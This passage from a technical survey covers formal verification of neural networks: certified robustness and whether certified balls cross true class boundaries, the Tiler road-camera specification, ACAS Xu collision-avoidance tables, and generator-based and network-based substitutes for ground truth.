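The network in this study had no certificates, and its output changed on all these images, so none of them is an invariance adversarial example for that network. They matter for other networks because one with a certificate at 8/255 for the original label on one of these test images would have to give the altered image the same label. A network with perfect certified accuracy at this radius would therefore label an image differently from most of the judges in about 2.8% of its certified balls. In another 4.4%, it would give a definite label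 to an image in which people could see no clear object. Real networks are far from perfect at this radius. The larger ones that Ghiasi and colleagues tested averaged about 29% certified accuracy.

These percentages are rough because the judges were few and worked on the project, and the images are only 32 pixels wide. But the attacks searched for images that would mislead one network, so a search for images that would change people's answers might find more of them. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would be right on about 90% of all the attacked images, assuming they made no mistakes on the 7,371 that the network classified correctly. They expect networks to stop improving close to this level, however much computing power goes into training.

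None of these studies found label changes at 2/255, a common radius for CIFAR-10 certificates. Truth proximity probably holds for more images at 2/255 than at 8/255, since the smaller ball around each image lies inside the larger one.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports similar results for larger photographs. The researchers used networks to alter ImageNet photographs, showed them to people for 0.2 seconds, and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. Alterations designed with an ordinary network hardly changed people's answers. When the researchers used a network trained to resist changes of L2 length 3, alterations of length 30 moved about 90% of the answers away from the original animal. In a second experiment, the researchers chose the new animal in advance, and people reported it 60% of the time, compared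 with about 11% expected by chance.

A perturbation of length 30 is well below the typical distance between two natural images. Spread evenly over such a photograph, it changes each colour value by about 20 steps out of 255. Gaziv and colleagues also moved photographs the same distance towards real photographs of the chosen animal, and this did not change people's answers. So there was a nearby image of a different class, but not in the direction of the sampled images. This is direct evidence against using the distance between samples as the distance to the true boundary.

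However, a length of 30 is ten times the largest radius that Cohen and colleagues reported, so the experiment does not show that those certified balls cross a boundary. A glimpse also may not reveal the ground truth. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reported that altered images can bias people who see them briefly, and a person who looked for longer might correct the mistake. In the study by Gaziv and colleagues, viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference, but even 0.8 seconds is short.

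Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, studied networks that classify the members of a graph, such as users of a social network, from their own features and their links. They generated artificial graphs of 1,000 members by a known random process, so they could calculate the most likely class of any new member exactly, without relying on human judgement. They measured distance as the number of links that an attacker adds or removes. Members had about four links on average.

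In one setting, the best possible classifier was right 68.4% of the time using the features alone and 91.7% of the time using the links as well. Adding one link to a member of the other class changed the most likely class for 9.1% of new members. This rose to 25.7% with two links, 46.8% with three and 66.6% with four. A network that kept its answer under any three changes would therefore be wrong on nearly half of the graphs with three such links added.

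Gosch and colleagues use "over-robustness" to mean robustness that extends past the point where the true class changes, and they found it in every graph neural network they tested. In a setting with less informative features, it made up 30.3% of the measured robustness of one common type of network. A method that also used the known labels of other nodes reduced this to 20.9%. They measured robustness with attacks, not certificates, and their reference answer is the most likely class, which may differ from a node's actual class. However, the reference answer is free of human error, and the radii are as small as one changed edge.

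A theorem also gives reason to expect short class-changing distances. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, consider any way of dividing all possible images of n by n pixels into classes. They prove that, for every class except possibly one, a change of L2 length proportional to √n can move all but a tiny fraction of its images into another class. Two grey images can be as much as n apart, so √n is relatively short when n is large. The ground truth is one such division, so the theorem applies to it. But the theorem is about all possible images, and photographs are a tiny and unusual part of them, so it does not give a value of ε*(x) for any particular photograph.

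### Distances that match the ground truth

If the L2 and L-infinity distances fit human judgement badly, the ideal replacement would be a distance aligned with the oracle. A distance is aligned if, for every input x, all inputs of the same class as x are closer to x than any input of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

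An aligned distance and one correctly labelled example of each class are enough to classify every input correctly. The classifier returns the label of the closest example, which is always right because an aligned distance puts an input closer to the example from its own class than to any other. Conversely, a perfect classifier is enough to define an aligned distance, which is 0 between two inputs if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it does not.

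An aligned distance would make certificates far more useful, because a ball with the right radius would contain exactly the inputs of one class. But alignment is a much stronger condition than truth proximity, which requires only that the radius at x be smaller than ε*(x). In the braking example, the ordinary distance is not aligned, since 31 m is closer to 29 m, where the right answer is different, than to 100 m, where it is the same. A radius of 1 m around 31 m is still safe. The lemma does not prove that finding a useful lower limit on ε*(x) is always as hard as finding a perfect classifier.

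Such a limit is sometimes plausible without measurement. Murray reported MNIST certificates with an L2 radius of 0.3, and almost any clearly written digit would remain the same digit after a change that small. But this judgement comes from knowing how people read digits, and nothing in the certificate supports it.

For photographs, researchers have tried distances that a network learns from human judgements of similarity. Addepalli and colleagues used one in training to produce altered images that keep their human label. A version based on an ordinary network failed to separate images that had kept their label from those that had lost it, but one based on an adversarially trained network did much better. A learned distance can therefore improve training, but if a certificate used one, the claim of correctness would depend on whether the network that computes the distance matches human judgement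 at every input in the ball. Showing this again requires evidence from outside the certificate.

### A separate radius for each input

A single radius for a whole dataset must be small enough for the inputs closest to the true boundary, which makes it needlessly small for the others. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* proves that for some problems with a clear gap between the classes, a radius even slightly above the workable limit makes the best robust classifier disagree with the most accurate one on half of all inputs.

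That paper's ideal radius for each input depends on the best possible predictor, so it also proposes a substitute that can be calculated from a labelled dataset. The substitute radius for each sample is at most half the distance to the nearest sample with a different label, so balls with different labels never overlap. The paper proves that, for some problems without random labels, a simple nearest-neighbour classifier trained on points from these balls converges to the right answers as the number of samples grows.

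With a limited number of samples, a ball may still cross the true boundary. In the dataset with only 25 m and 40 m, the method gives a radius of 7.5 m around 25 m, so the ball extends 2.5 m past the true boundary at 30 m. Adding a correctly labelled sample at 31 m reduces the radius to 3 m, and the ball no longer reaches the boundary. A new sample can thus show that an earlier radius was too large, but not having such a sample does not prove that a radius is safe.

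Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, replace the ball with a region that also adapts its shape. The region around x contains every point that is closer to x than to any input of another class. If obstacles can appear at any distance, the region around 31 m is everything above 30.5 m, which is halfway to the true boundary. This region is far larger than the ball of radius 1 m, yet it contains no inputs of another class. They prove that a classifier can be constant on all these regions without losing accuracy, and that no equally accurate classifier can have larger regions everywhere.

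But drawing these regions requires already knowing which inputs belong to which class. Also, if an input never occurs in the data, the approach gives it the label of the nearest input that does. Under this rule, the altered MNIST digits keep their original labels, which people often disagreed with.

Suppose someone could prove, for a given x, that ε*(x) is greater than some value s. If the network's output at x were right, it would then also be right at every input that belongs to a class and lies within the smaller of s and the certified radius. Proving such a bound requires knowledge of the true boundary, because distances between samples give only upper limits on ε*(x) and the network's own margin measures the distance to the network's decision boundary.

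## What ground truth over whole regions requires

To prove that a network is correct over a region, someone must know enough about the right answer at every input in it. That takes four things:

- **Which inputs can occur.** Almost every possible list of pixel values looks like noise. Only the lists that a camera could record from some scene have a right answer.
- **Which outputs are acceptable** for each of those inputs.
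- **Bounds on the right answer over pieces of the region.** Nobody can check infinitely many inputs one by one. The proof therefore divides the region into finitely many pieces and needs, for each piece, a statement about the right answer that holds for every input in it.
- **A proof that the pieces cover the region,** because an unchecked gap could contain errors.

The possible inputs and their acceptable outputs together form a specification.

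Let the pieces be P₁ to Pₙ, and let Aᵢ be a set of outputs that are all acceptable for every input in Pᵢ. If a verifier proves, for every i, that the network's output lies in Aᵢ throughout Pᵢ, then the network is correct over the region, because each input belongs to at least one piece.

Existing verifiers can bound the output over a piece, since a robustness certificate requires the same calculation, but they cannot supply the set Aᵢ. Certified accuracy uses a single piece, the ball, and takes the centre's recorded label as the only member of A. That choice is valid when truth proximity holds and the label is correct.

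### When a piece contains a class boundary

Suppose the region runs from 28 m to 32 m and the right rule is again to brake below 30 m. If the whole region is treated as one piece, no single answer is right throughout it, so the set A is empty and no network can pass, not even one that follows the rule exactly. To avoid this, one can split the piece, accept either answer in a stated band, or require only a one-sided property.

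The table applies these options to three networks: the earlier one that brakes below 27 m, a better one that brakes below 30.3 m, and one that always brakes. Each entry gives the distances at which the network violates the requirement.

| Requirement between 28 m and 32 m | Brakes below 27 m | Brakes below 30.3 m | Always brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split at 30 m, with one right answer on each side | 28 m to 30 m | 30 m to 30.3 m | 30 m to 32 m |
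| Accept either answer from 29 m to 31 m | 28 m to 29 m | none | 31 m to 32 m |
| Never output "do not brake" below 30 m | 28 m to 30 m | none | none |

Splitting keeps the exact rule, but we have to know where to cut. If we know only that the boundary lies between 29.5 m and 30.5 m, we can state the right answer from 28 m to 29.5 m and from 30.5 m to 32 m, but not for the metre in between, however finely we cut. Even if we know the boundary exactly, some of the region usually remains unproved. Verifiers normally work with intervals that include their end points, so the pieces on both sides of the cut contain 30 m, and the network cannot give both answers there. Smaller pieces narrow the unproved strip but do not remove it.

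A band avoids this problem because the network may switch anywhere inside it, but someone has to justify the band's width. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers one metre in 0.05 seconds, so an engineer might accept a switch at 29 m instead of 30 m. That judgement depends on knowledge of cars and brakes, which analysing the network cannot provide.

The one-sided property needs the right answer only where a mistake is dangerous, but a network that always brakes satisfies it. A second requirement, such as never braking beyond 40 m, would exclude that network. Together, the two requirements leave a band from 30 m to 40 m in which either output is acceptable.

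### From states of the world to error bounds

For a distance reading, a person can write down the right answer directly. For an image this is much harder, because no simple formula turns pixels into the position of the camera or of an obstacle. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, avoid the difficulty by working in the opposite direction. They start from a known state of the world and calculate the image that it would produce. Their specification has three parts:

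- The state space S contains every state of the world that the proof should cover, such as every camera position within stated limits.
- The observation process g gives, for each state s, the set g(s) of inputs that this state can produce. An input is feasible if at least one state in S can produce it.
- The truth function λ gives the right answer λ(s) for each state.

Two states may produce the same image, which then has more than one possible right answer. Yang and Rinard define the error on an image as the largest difference between the network's output and any of these answers. If two camera positions 2 units apart gave the same image, no network could have an error below 1 unit on that image.

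Their algorithm, Tiler, has five steps for a network that predicts a number:

1. Divide S into finitely many cells that together cover it. The images that the states in a cell can produce form a tile in the space of inputs.
2. For each cell, find numbers l and u such that λ(s) lies between them for every state s in the cell.
3. Find a box that encloses the tile. A tile can have a complicated shape, while a box in the road-camera case below just gives each pixel a lowest and a highest value.
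4. Use a verifier to find numbers l′ and u′ such that the network's output lies between them for every image in the box.
5. Calculate the error bound for the cell, max(u′ − l, u − l′).

Suppose a cell contains camera positions from 10.0 to 10.1 units to the right of the centreline, and the network's output over the box lies between 9.7 and 10.6. The error bound is max(10.6 − 10.0, 10.1 − 9.7) = 0.6 units. A perfect network with outputs from 10.0 to 10.1 would still get a bound of 0.1, the width of the cell, because the calculation compares the two ranges without matching each image to its own position.

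The bound is sound for any state s in S and any image x that s can produce. The cells cover S, so s lies in one of them, and its right answer λ(s) lies between l and u. The image x lies in that cell's tile, and therefore in its box, so the output f(x) lies between l′ and u′. The output can therefore exceed the right answer by at most u′ − l and fall short of it by at most u − l′. The error is at most the larger of these two numbers.

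The largest error bound over all cells limits the error for every feasible image. For a particular feasible image, a tighter limit is the largest error bound among the boxes that contain it. Boxes can overlap, so the state that produced the image might lie in any of the corresponding cells.

For classification, step 2 produces the set of classes that occur in the cell, and step 4 produces a range for each class's score. Yang and Rinard give the cell a guarantee only if it contains exactly one class and the lowest possible score of that class is above the highest possible score of every other class. Suppose the score for "brake" lies between 2.1 and 3.0 and the score for "do not brake" lies between 0.4 and 1.8. A cell whose only class is "brake" then gets the guarantee. If the second range extends to 2.3, the ranges overlap and the cell gets no guarantee, although the network might still be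 right on every image in it.

A boundary between classes weakens the guarantee more than a gradual change in a numerical answer does. If the right answer changes by 0.1 across a cell, the error bound for a perfect network is 0.1, but if the cell contains two classes, even a perfect network gets no guarantee. The only remedies are to split the cell or relax the specification. Overlap between boxes also matters, because if two cells have different right answers and some image lies in both boxes, at most one of the cells can pass.

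### A camera above a road

Yang and Rinard applied the method to a simulated camera 20 length units above a straight, flat road. They suggest a scale of about 5 cm per unit, which puts the camera at a height of 1 m and makes each lane 2.5 m wide. The camera can move up to 40 units to either side of the centreline and turn up to 60° to the left or right. The network has to estimate both state variables, offset and angle, from a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels.

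The observation process calculates each pixel's brightness by following a straight ray from the pixel's centre into the scene and recording the brightness of the point where the ray ends. The road has a brightness of 0.3, the centreline 0.7, the side lines 1.0 and the sky 0. The truth function returns the offset and angle that produced the image.

Yang and Rinard trained a small convolutional network on 130,000 images from this process. They then divided the state space into 960,000 cells (800 × 1,200), each measuring 0.1 units by 0.1°. To bound the images from each cell, they worked out which part of the road each pixel's ray could reach as the camera moved within the cell, and took the lowest and highest brightness there. They then solved exactly for the network's smallest and largest possible offset and angle outputs within these bounds. This required four optimisation problems per cell,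 or 3.84 million in total, and took about 15 hours on 40 processors.

| Quantity | Largest error found by sampling | Proved upper bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | 9.12 units (about 46 cm) | 12.66 units (about 63 cm) |
| Angle | 4.08° | 7.13° |

The sampled figures come from images that Yang and Rinard generated on a finer grid inside each cell. The network actually makes these errors, so the true worst case must lie between the two columns. The network is correct on every feasible image if the tolerance is 13 units, but not if it is 9, because sampling found an error of 9.12. The results do not show whether it is correct on every feasible image at a tolerance of 11.

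An offset error of 63 cm would be large in a lane 2.5 m wide, but the bounds are much lower for most states. For 99% of the state space, the proved bound on the offset error is below 2.65 units, or about 13 cm. In most regions with large bounds, the network's actual errors are large too, so the results also show where it needs improvement. But the 99% is a share of the grid of offsets and angles, not of driving time, and a car is unlikely to spend equal time in every part of the grid.

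### The cost of smaller cells and more variables

Smaller cells tighten the bounds because the range of right answers in each cell is narrower and each box contains fewer images that do not belong to its tile. Yang and Rinard tried cell sizes from 0.05 to 0.8 and found better bounds with each reduction. The total time was lowest at a cell size of about 0.2. It rose below that size because there were more problems to solve, and above it because a larger box leaves more of the network's ReLUs undecided, which makes each problem harder.

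The number of variables matters more. If the camera's height could also vary and we divided its range into 100 steps, there would be 96 million cells. If each took as long as before, the calculation would take 1,500 hours, or about 62 days, on the same 40 processors. The cells are independent, so 4,000 processors could finish in 15 hours. But adding another car to the scene would require at least two variables for its position and one for its heading. With 100 steps for each and the camera height fixed again, there would be 960 billion cells, which would take 40 processors about 1,700 years.

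Using 10 steps per variable instead of 100 would reduce these numbers, but each box would have to enclose ten times the range of each new variable, which would loosen the bounds and make the problems harder. Yang and Rinard expect their method to work well where the state has few variables and the observation process can be modelled precisely. A street scene with pedestrians, weather and parked cars meets neither condition.

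### What the proof assumes about the camera

The theorem covers the images that the observation process can produce. In the road-camera case, that process has no sensor noise, blur, shadows, worn paint, bends or other vehicles, and each state produces exactly one image. The definition of g allows several images per state, so one could add limited noise by widening every pixel's range. The proof would remain sound, but the wider boxes would give looser bounds on the output. A learned camera model could produce more realistic images, but the result would then depend on that model's accuracy.

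To use the error bound for a new image, one must know the image is feasible. Deciding this exactly means finding out whether some offset and angle would produce the image, which is close to the problem the network is meant to solve. Yang and Rinard know of no computationally practical method for this, even with only two variables.

It is easy to check whether an image lies in one of the boxes by comparing each pixel with its range. But a box treats the pixels as independent, so it contains images that no camera position could produce, such as one where neighbouring pixels on the same painted line take values from opposite ends of their ranges. For an image x in a box, the method guarantees only that some feasible image x′ lies in the same box, that the network's output for x′ is correct within the tolerance, and that the outputs for x and x′ lie within the same bounds. If no state produces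 x, the specification defines no correct output for it.

A photograph of a real road would probably fail even the box check. The upper half of every simulated image shows sky with a brightness of exactly 0, so all the boxes fix those pixels at 0. One slightly brighter sky pixel puts an image outside every box, where the theorem gives no information about the network's output.

### When a table already gives the answers

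Checking a network is simpler when its inputs are a few measured numbers and somebody has already worked out an answer for each combination. Researchers often study this case using ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which requires no action. The choice depends on the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

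*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each table lists the expected cost of every advisory in nearly 90 million situations, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest cost. A table takes up 944 MB, which is a lot for the computer on a small aircraft, so other researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the tables. Nine networks replace each table and together use about 0.5 MB.

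The table can serve as the oracle for these networks. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) used it to check networks region by region. *DEEL AI Certification workgroup* (Pagetti, 2022), slides by a member of the same team, calls this case the "simplest situation (surrogate model with golden truth)".

Damour and colleagues divided the space of situations into boxes whose corners are neighbouring entries in the table. A network passes on a box if every advisory it can give there matches the table's advisory for at least one corner. In 87% of the boxes, all corners have the same advisory, so the network must give that one throughout. The other boxes contain a boundary between advisories, and there the rule accepts any of the corner advisories, as the band does in the braking example. The team first tried bound propagation on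 every box, then used exact solvers where the bounds were too loose.

Some boxes failed, and for these the proposed system uses a stored extract of the table instead of the network. The combined system therefore agrees with the table under this rule throughout the region checked, although the network alone does not. At 24 bytes per failed box, the storage figures imply about 41,000 failures for the previously published networks and about 170 for each of two designs that the team itself trained.

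The check covered 304,000 boxes defined by the distance and the two angles. Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds of the two aircraft at 438 and 414 feet per second, which they describe as the worst case most of the time. The proof does not cover the situations where other speeds are worse. Including both speeds would raise the number of boxes to about 36.8 million. Boniol and colleagues cite later work in which the networks and the stored extract for one table needed about 65 MB, even with one variable fixed.

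An average score would not show where such an extract is needed. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the published networks with individual entries in the table. The networks matched it for 92% to 99% of the situations where the table gives "clear of conflict", but for only 57% to 70% of those where it requires a turn, which are the situations the system exists to handle. Not every mismatch is dangerous, since a network might give a strong left turn instead of a weak one.

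Boniol and colleagues also stored the table's advisories in an exact compressed form, a binary decision diagram, which works like a decision tree in which identical branches share storage. Each diagram compiles to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB and gives the same advisory as the table for every situation the table lists. If the complete answer fits in a table, exact compression may therefore remove the need to use a network and prove it correct. However, the diagrams do not keep the costs, which the system needs to avoid several aircraft at once.

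### What agreement with a table leaves open

A table has entries only at grid points, so its users need a rule for situations between them. Damour and colleagues accept the advisory at any corner of the surrounding grid cell, while Boniol and colleagues use the nearest entry. ACAS X, the related system for manned aircraft, interpolates the scores (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015, *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*).

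These rules can disagree. Suppose the costs at one corner are 0 for a left turn, 10 for a right turn and 4 for no action, and at the next corner they are 10, 0 and 4, so the advisory is left at the first corner and right at the second. Halfway between them, the interpolated costs are 5, 5 and 4, so the best choice is no action, which is not the advisory at either corner. A network that chose no action there would be right under one rule and wrong under the other two.

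The table itself may also be wrong. Boniol and colleagues tested ten properties that earlier researchers had written to check the networks, and found that four fail in at least one of the five tables. Where a table violates a property, no network can both match the table and satisfy the property. Researchers had proved the properties for only some of the 45 networks, so a failure may mean that the property was too broad rather than that the table is unsafe. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the ground truth should be the table or the properties.

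Jeannin and colleagues compared the ACAS X tables for manned aircraft with a reference based on the physics of flight. The system's designers had calculated the tables by optimisation, mainly to make near collisions unlikely but also to avoid unnecessary alerts to pilots. In a near collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Jeannin and colleagues worked out regions in which following an advisory provably prevents a near collision, provided that the intruder flies straight and the system knows both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly.

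In a longer paper on the same system, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017) extended the regions to allow for later changes of advisory, then checked 648 billion combinations of table values. Depending on the delay and acceleration assumed for the pilot, they found between 32 million and 899 million combinations (at most 0.14%) where the table's advisory did not meet the proved condition but another advisory did. Some of these cases may be harmless, because the condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a test and not a verification, because it does not cover the interpolated values between table entries.

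One can also check a network directly against such regions. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) does this for a simplified system that tells pilots to climb or descend. It tests a one-sided property, which only forbids the network from giving an unsafe advisory when a safe one exists. An advisory counts as safe if a later advisory could still prevent a near collision. The team divided the unsafe regions into 42,032 pieces and searched each for a violation, which took 11 hours. They found violations in 3,957 pieces, or about 9.4%, and in two thirds of these the network's output was "clear of conflict".

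Many of the violations were at boundaries between advisories. In some places, the region where climbing is unsafe meets the region where descending is unsafe at a single point, and no other advisory is safe nearby. To pass, the network would have to switch between climb and descend advisories at exactly that point. Julian and colleagues call this requirement "too strict" and propose checking only where at least two advisories are safe, so that the network doesn't have to switch at an exact point. The change would also exclude situations with just one safe advisory, where a wrong choice may be dangerous. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) also checks networks for vertical collision avoidance against advisories that have been proved safe. In one unsafe case, a network reversed an earlier advisory to climb and advised descending at 1,500 feet per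 minute or more.

All these checks concern one output at a time, but a collision-avoidance system issues a new advisory every second while the aircraft move. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed whole flights controlled by the ACAS Xu networks. They rounded each state to a grid, which turns a region into a finite list of inputs, so running the network on every input checks the rounded system completely. They then worked backwards from every possible near collision in one-second steps to see whether a flight could have begun with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range.

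Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They proved the rounded system safe only after placing tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed. Without those limits, they made the grid finer until they found flights in which the original networks, without rounding, also led to a near collision.

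## Substitutes for ground truth when the world cannot be modelled exactly

Someone could calculate the right answer for every state of the road camera and the collision-avoidance tables, but nobody can do this for photographs of real streets. A program that could reliably pick out the images with a pedestrian would already be a pedestrian detector. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2023) makes the same point about machine learning in general, saying that writing a proper specification of the inputs by hand is "no easier than directly programming a solution".

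It is also unclear which inputs a specification should cover. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, use the term "data manifold" for the inputs that a network will encounter, and note that this set rarely has a precise mathematical definition. Specifications usually approximate it with small balls around the training inputs, which again assumes truth proximity.

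Researchers have therefore proposed stand-ins for the truth that a verifier can work with. Suppose the output is a number, such as a distance, and let s(x) be the stand-in's answer for the input x. If f(x) is always within a of s(x), and s(x) is always within b of the truth c(x), then

|f(x) − c(x)| ≤ |f(x) − s(x)| + |s(x) − c(x)| ≤ a + b.

A verifier can certify that a network is robust, but evidence that its outputs are correct has to come from elsewhere. The proposals differ mainly in how to get that evidence.

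### Images drawn from known geometry

Yang and Rinard modelled a whole scene, which had to be very simple. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) models a single flat object of known shape, such as a traffic sign or the markings on a runway. It describes the object as a set of polygons. For any camera pose (three position coordinates and three angles), the generator calculates where each corner falls on the camera's sensor, marks the pixels inside each polygon, and combines the polygons into a black-and-white image. The generator has no trained weights, because all its parameters come from the camera and the object.

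They then train a network to recover the pose from the image, and test it on a grid of poses with steps of 50 mm and 5°. Their bound on the error at any pose, including poses between the grid points, is

(δ + η)(L_g L_f + 1) + ε.

Here ε is the largest error on the grid, η is the grid step, L_g and L_f are Lipschitz constants of the generator and the network, and δ is the largest distance between two poses that produce the same image. For a sign that warns of slow vehicles, the position bound is 50 × (1 × 0.1651 + 1) + 375.42 = 433.68 mm.

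| Object | Largest position error on the grid | Position bound | Largest angle error on the grid | Angle bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-vehicle sign | 375.42 mm | 433.68 mm | 15.98° | 21.81° |
| Runway markings (scale model) | 1,963.32 mm | 2,033.20 mm | 24.46° | 31.45° |

These bounds are loose for a sign between 0.35 and 1.5 m from the camera. The network's median position error was 57.3 mm, much smaller than the bounds. Four classical geometric methods had median errors between 3.7 and 10.5 mm, but they gave no usable answer for 14% to 30% of the poses, and their worst angle errors were between 66° and 82°.

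The bound assumes that the object is fully visible, that only a limited number of pixels differ from the ideal drawing, and that other objects intrude only slightly. It also assumes that the object is the one in the model. A half-size copy of the sign at half the distance gives the same black-and-white image, so the network would output the same position for both.

Santa Cruz and colleagues assume δ is 0 because no two grid poses gave the same image. But as they point out, a camera movement too small to change any pixel leaves the image the same, so the true δ is above 0.

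The other problem is L_g, which the paper sets to 1. The distance between two black-and-white images is the square root of the number of pixels that differ, so it is either 0 or at least 1. With L_g = 1, any two poses less than one unit apart would have to give identical images. By the same chain argument that applied to truth proximity, every pose would then give the same image. Since the images do change, no finite constant can be right. A complete proof would need a separate limit on how much the image can change between neighbouring grid poses. This problem does not affect ε, which makes up most of the position bound.

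Researchers can check the generator against a real camera, which is its great advantage. Santa Cruz and colleagues photographed the sign from positions recorded by a motion-capture system, and report a maximum deviation of about 3 pixels at full resolution. Their theory allows for such differences by adding L_f × √n to the bound when up to n pixels differ from the ideal drawing. Suppose the sign's outline is 1,000 pixels long and lies 3 pixels away from where the generator puts it. Up to 3,000 pixels then differ, and the bound for the sign grows by 0.1651 × √3000, or about 9 mm in position and 9° in angle.

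### Images from a learned generator

A street scene contains too many objects to describe with polygons, but a network can learn from examples to generate images of it. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) does this for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. The generator, a small network called a world model, takes the distance to the obstacle, the car's speed, and a few physical conditions such as lighting, and returns a 32-by-32-pixel image. Each condition can vary within a stated range, so a verifier can bound all the images the generator could produce at a given distance and speed.

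One network estimates the distance to the obstacle from an image, and a second chooses how hard to brake. The specification requires only that the car stop before it reaches the obstacle, so it needs no image labels. Akinwande and colleagues divided the starting states (distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s) into 10,000 cells. They first searched each cell for a simulated crash. If they found none, they tried to prove that every starting state in the cell is safe under every covered condition.

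They also tested their procedure on an older generative adversarial network (GAN) that produces greyscale images and that an earlier team had tried to verify.

| Generator | Method | Proved safe | Crash found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | Earlier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| GAN, grey images | New | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, colour images | New | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

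For colour images, the procedure resolved almost 82% of the cells, including those where it found a crash. It proved about 47% of all cells safe. The team had yet to analyse nearly all the unresolved cells, and estimates that finishing would take about 3,600 hours on a graphics processor.

The crashes are not necessarily evidence of poor networks, because in most of the cells with crashes no controller could have prevented a collision. The constants in the car's model limit deceleration to 7.93 m/s², so a car at speed v needs at least v²/15.86 metres to stop, or about 57 m at 30 m/s. Averaged over the whole grid, even full braking from the first moment cannot prevent a collision in about 32% of the states.

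Resolving a larger share of cells also does not provide better evidence about a real car. The procedure resolved every cell for the GAN, yet the GAN's images reproduce the scene's average brightness and lose its structure. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the GAN scored 0.449 against held-out frames from the driving simulator, and the colour world model scored 0.823. The colour model's result also applies to a distance network that is easier to verify but less accurate than the one in the original benchmark, with an average error of 0.384 m instead of 0.166 m.

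Even the better generator was trained on simulated frames, and Akinwande and colleagues tested it only on simulated frames. They state that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". If real glare or rain creates an image the generator cannot produce, the proof does not cover it.

A crash found with the generator is easier to check than a proof of safety, because no single test could confirm that a whole cell is safe. To check a crash, an engineer can recreate its starting state in the simulator or on a test track and see whether the car really fails to stop.

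### A second network as the specification

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using a highly specialised second network, a "specification network", to express what a requirement means. For example, let g be a network that detects pedestrians and f the network under test. A requirement could then be

for all images x: if g(x) = "pedestrian", then f(x) = "brake".

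A verifier can handle this formula because g, like f, is a fixed function with known weights.

If the proof succeeds, f brakes whenever g detects a pedestrian, so f can fail to brake for a pedestrian only when g misses that pedestrian. If g misses 2 of 1,000 pedestrians in a test, f fails to brake for at most those 2.

Running f on the same 1,000 images would also show this, without a proof. The proof becomes more useful when f changes often, since engineers can check each new version against the same g without collecting new labels. It is least useful if f and g learned from the same data, because they may have learned the same mistakes. In the experiment by Afzal and colleagues, a group of networks was already unreliable for judging altered digits.

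The formula's "for all images" includes random noise, since g produces an output for every list of pixel values. If g outputs "pedestrian" for some noisy image, the formula requires f to brake for it too, and a verifier may reject f because of an image that no camera would ever record. Restricting the formula to realistic images requires a definition of those images, and the lack of such a definition was the original problem.

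Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, use other networks to translate a requirement from plain language. One of their examples is that a bird should be classified correctly even if its beak is hidden. A language model extracts the object ("bird beak") and the action ("occlude") from the sentence. A general-purpose object detector then finds the beak in a given photograph, and after the user has approved the region, a program writes a query for an existing verifier:

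for all x′ obtained from x by masking the beak: N(x′) = N(x),

where N is the bird classifier. The sentence asks for a correct classification, but the query asks only for an unchanged one. The classifier in their experiments was right on 74.58% of images. For the other quarter, a successful proof would show that the bird stays misclassified when its beak is hidden.

If the user wants a constant answer, a robustness property expresses the requirement exactly. In another of their examples, a credit decision should not change for applicants younger than 50. Proving that the output is constant is enough to prove that this requirement is met, whether or not the decision was a good one.

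The translation can also fail. The language models identified the object and the action correctly in 85% to 100% of cases, but the detector found the right part of the bird in only 55% of cases with the best of its four settings. At least one setting succeeded in 83% of cases, but someone would have to know which one to use each time. If the detector marks a wing instead of the beak and the user doesn't notice, the verifier's proof is valid but applies to the wing.

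### Internal activation patterns

Geng and colleagues begin by criticising what they call "data as specification", the practice of certifying balls around labelled examples. They show a handwritten 1 from the MNIST test set whose closest training image is at an L-infinity distance of 0.5294. An altered image lies only 0.2 from that training image, and the network classifies it as an 8. Nobody can certify a ball around the training image that reaches the test image, because the ball would also contain the misclassified one. They report that certifiable balls around the training images cover none of the test images.

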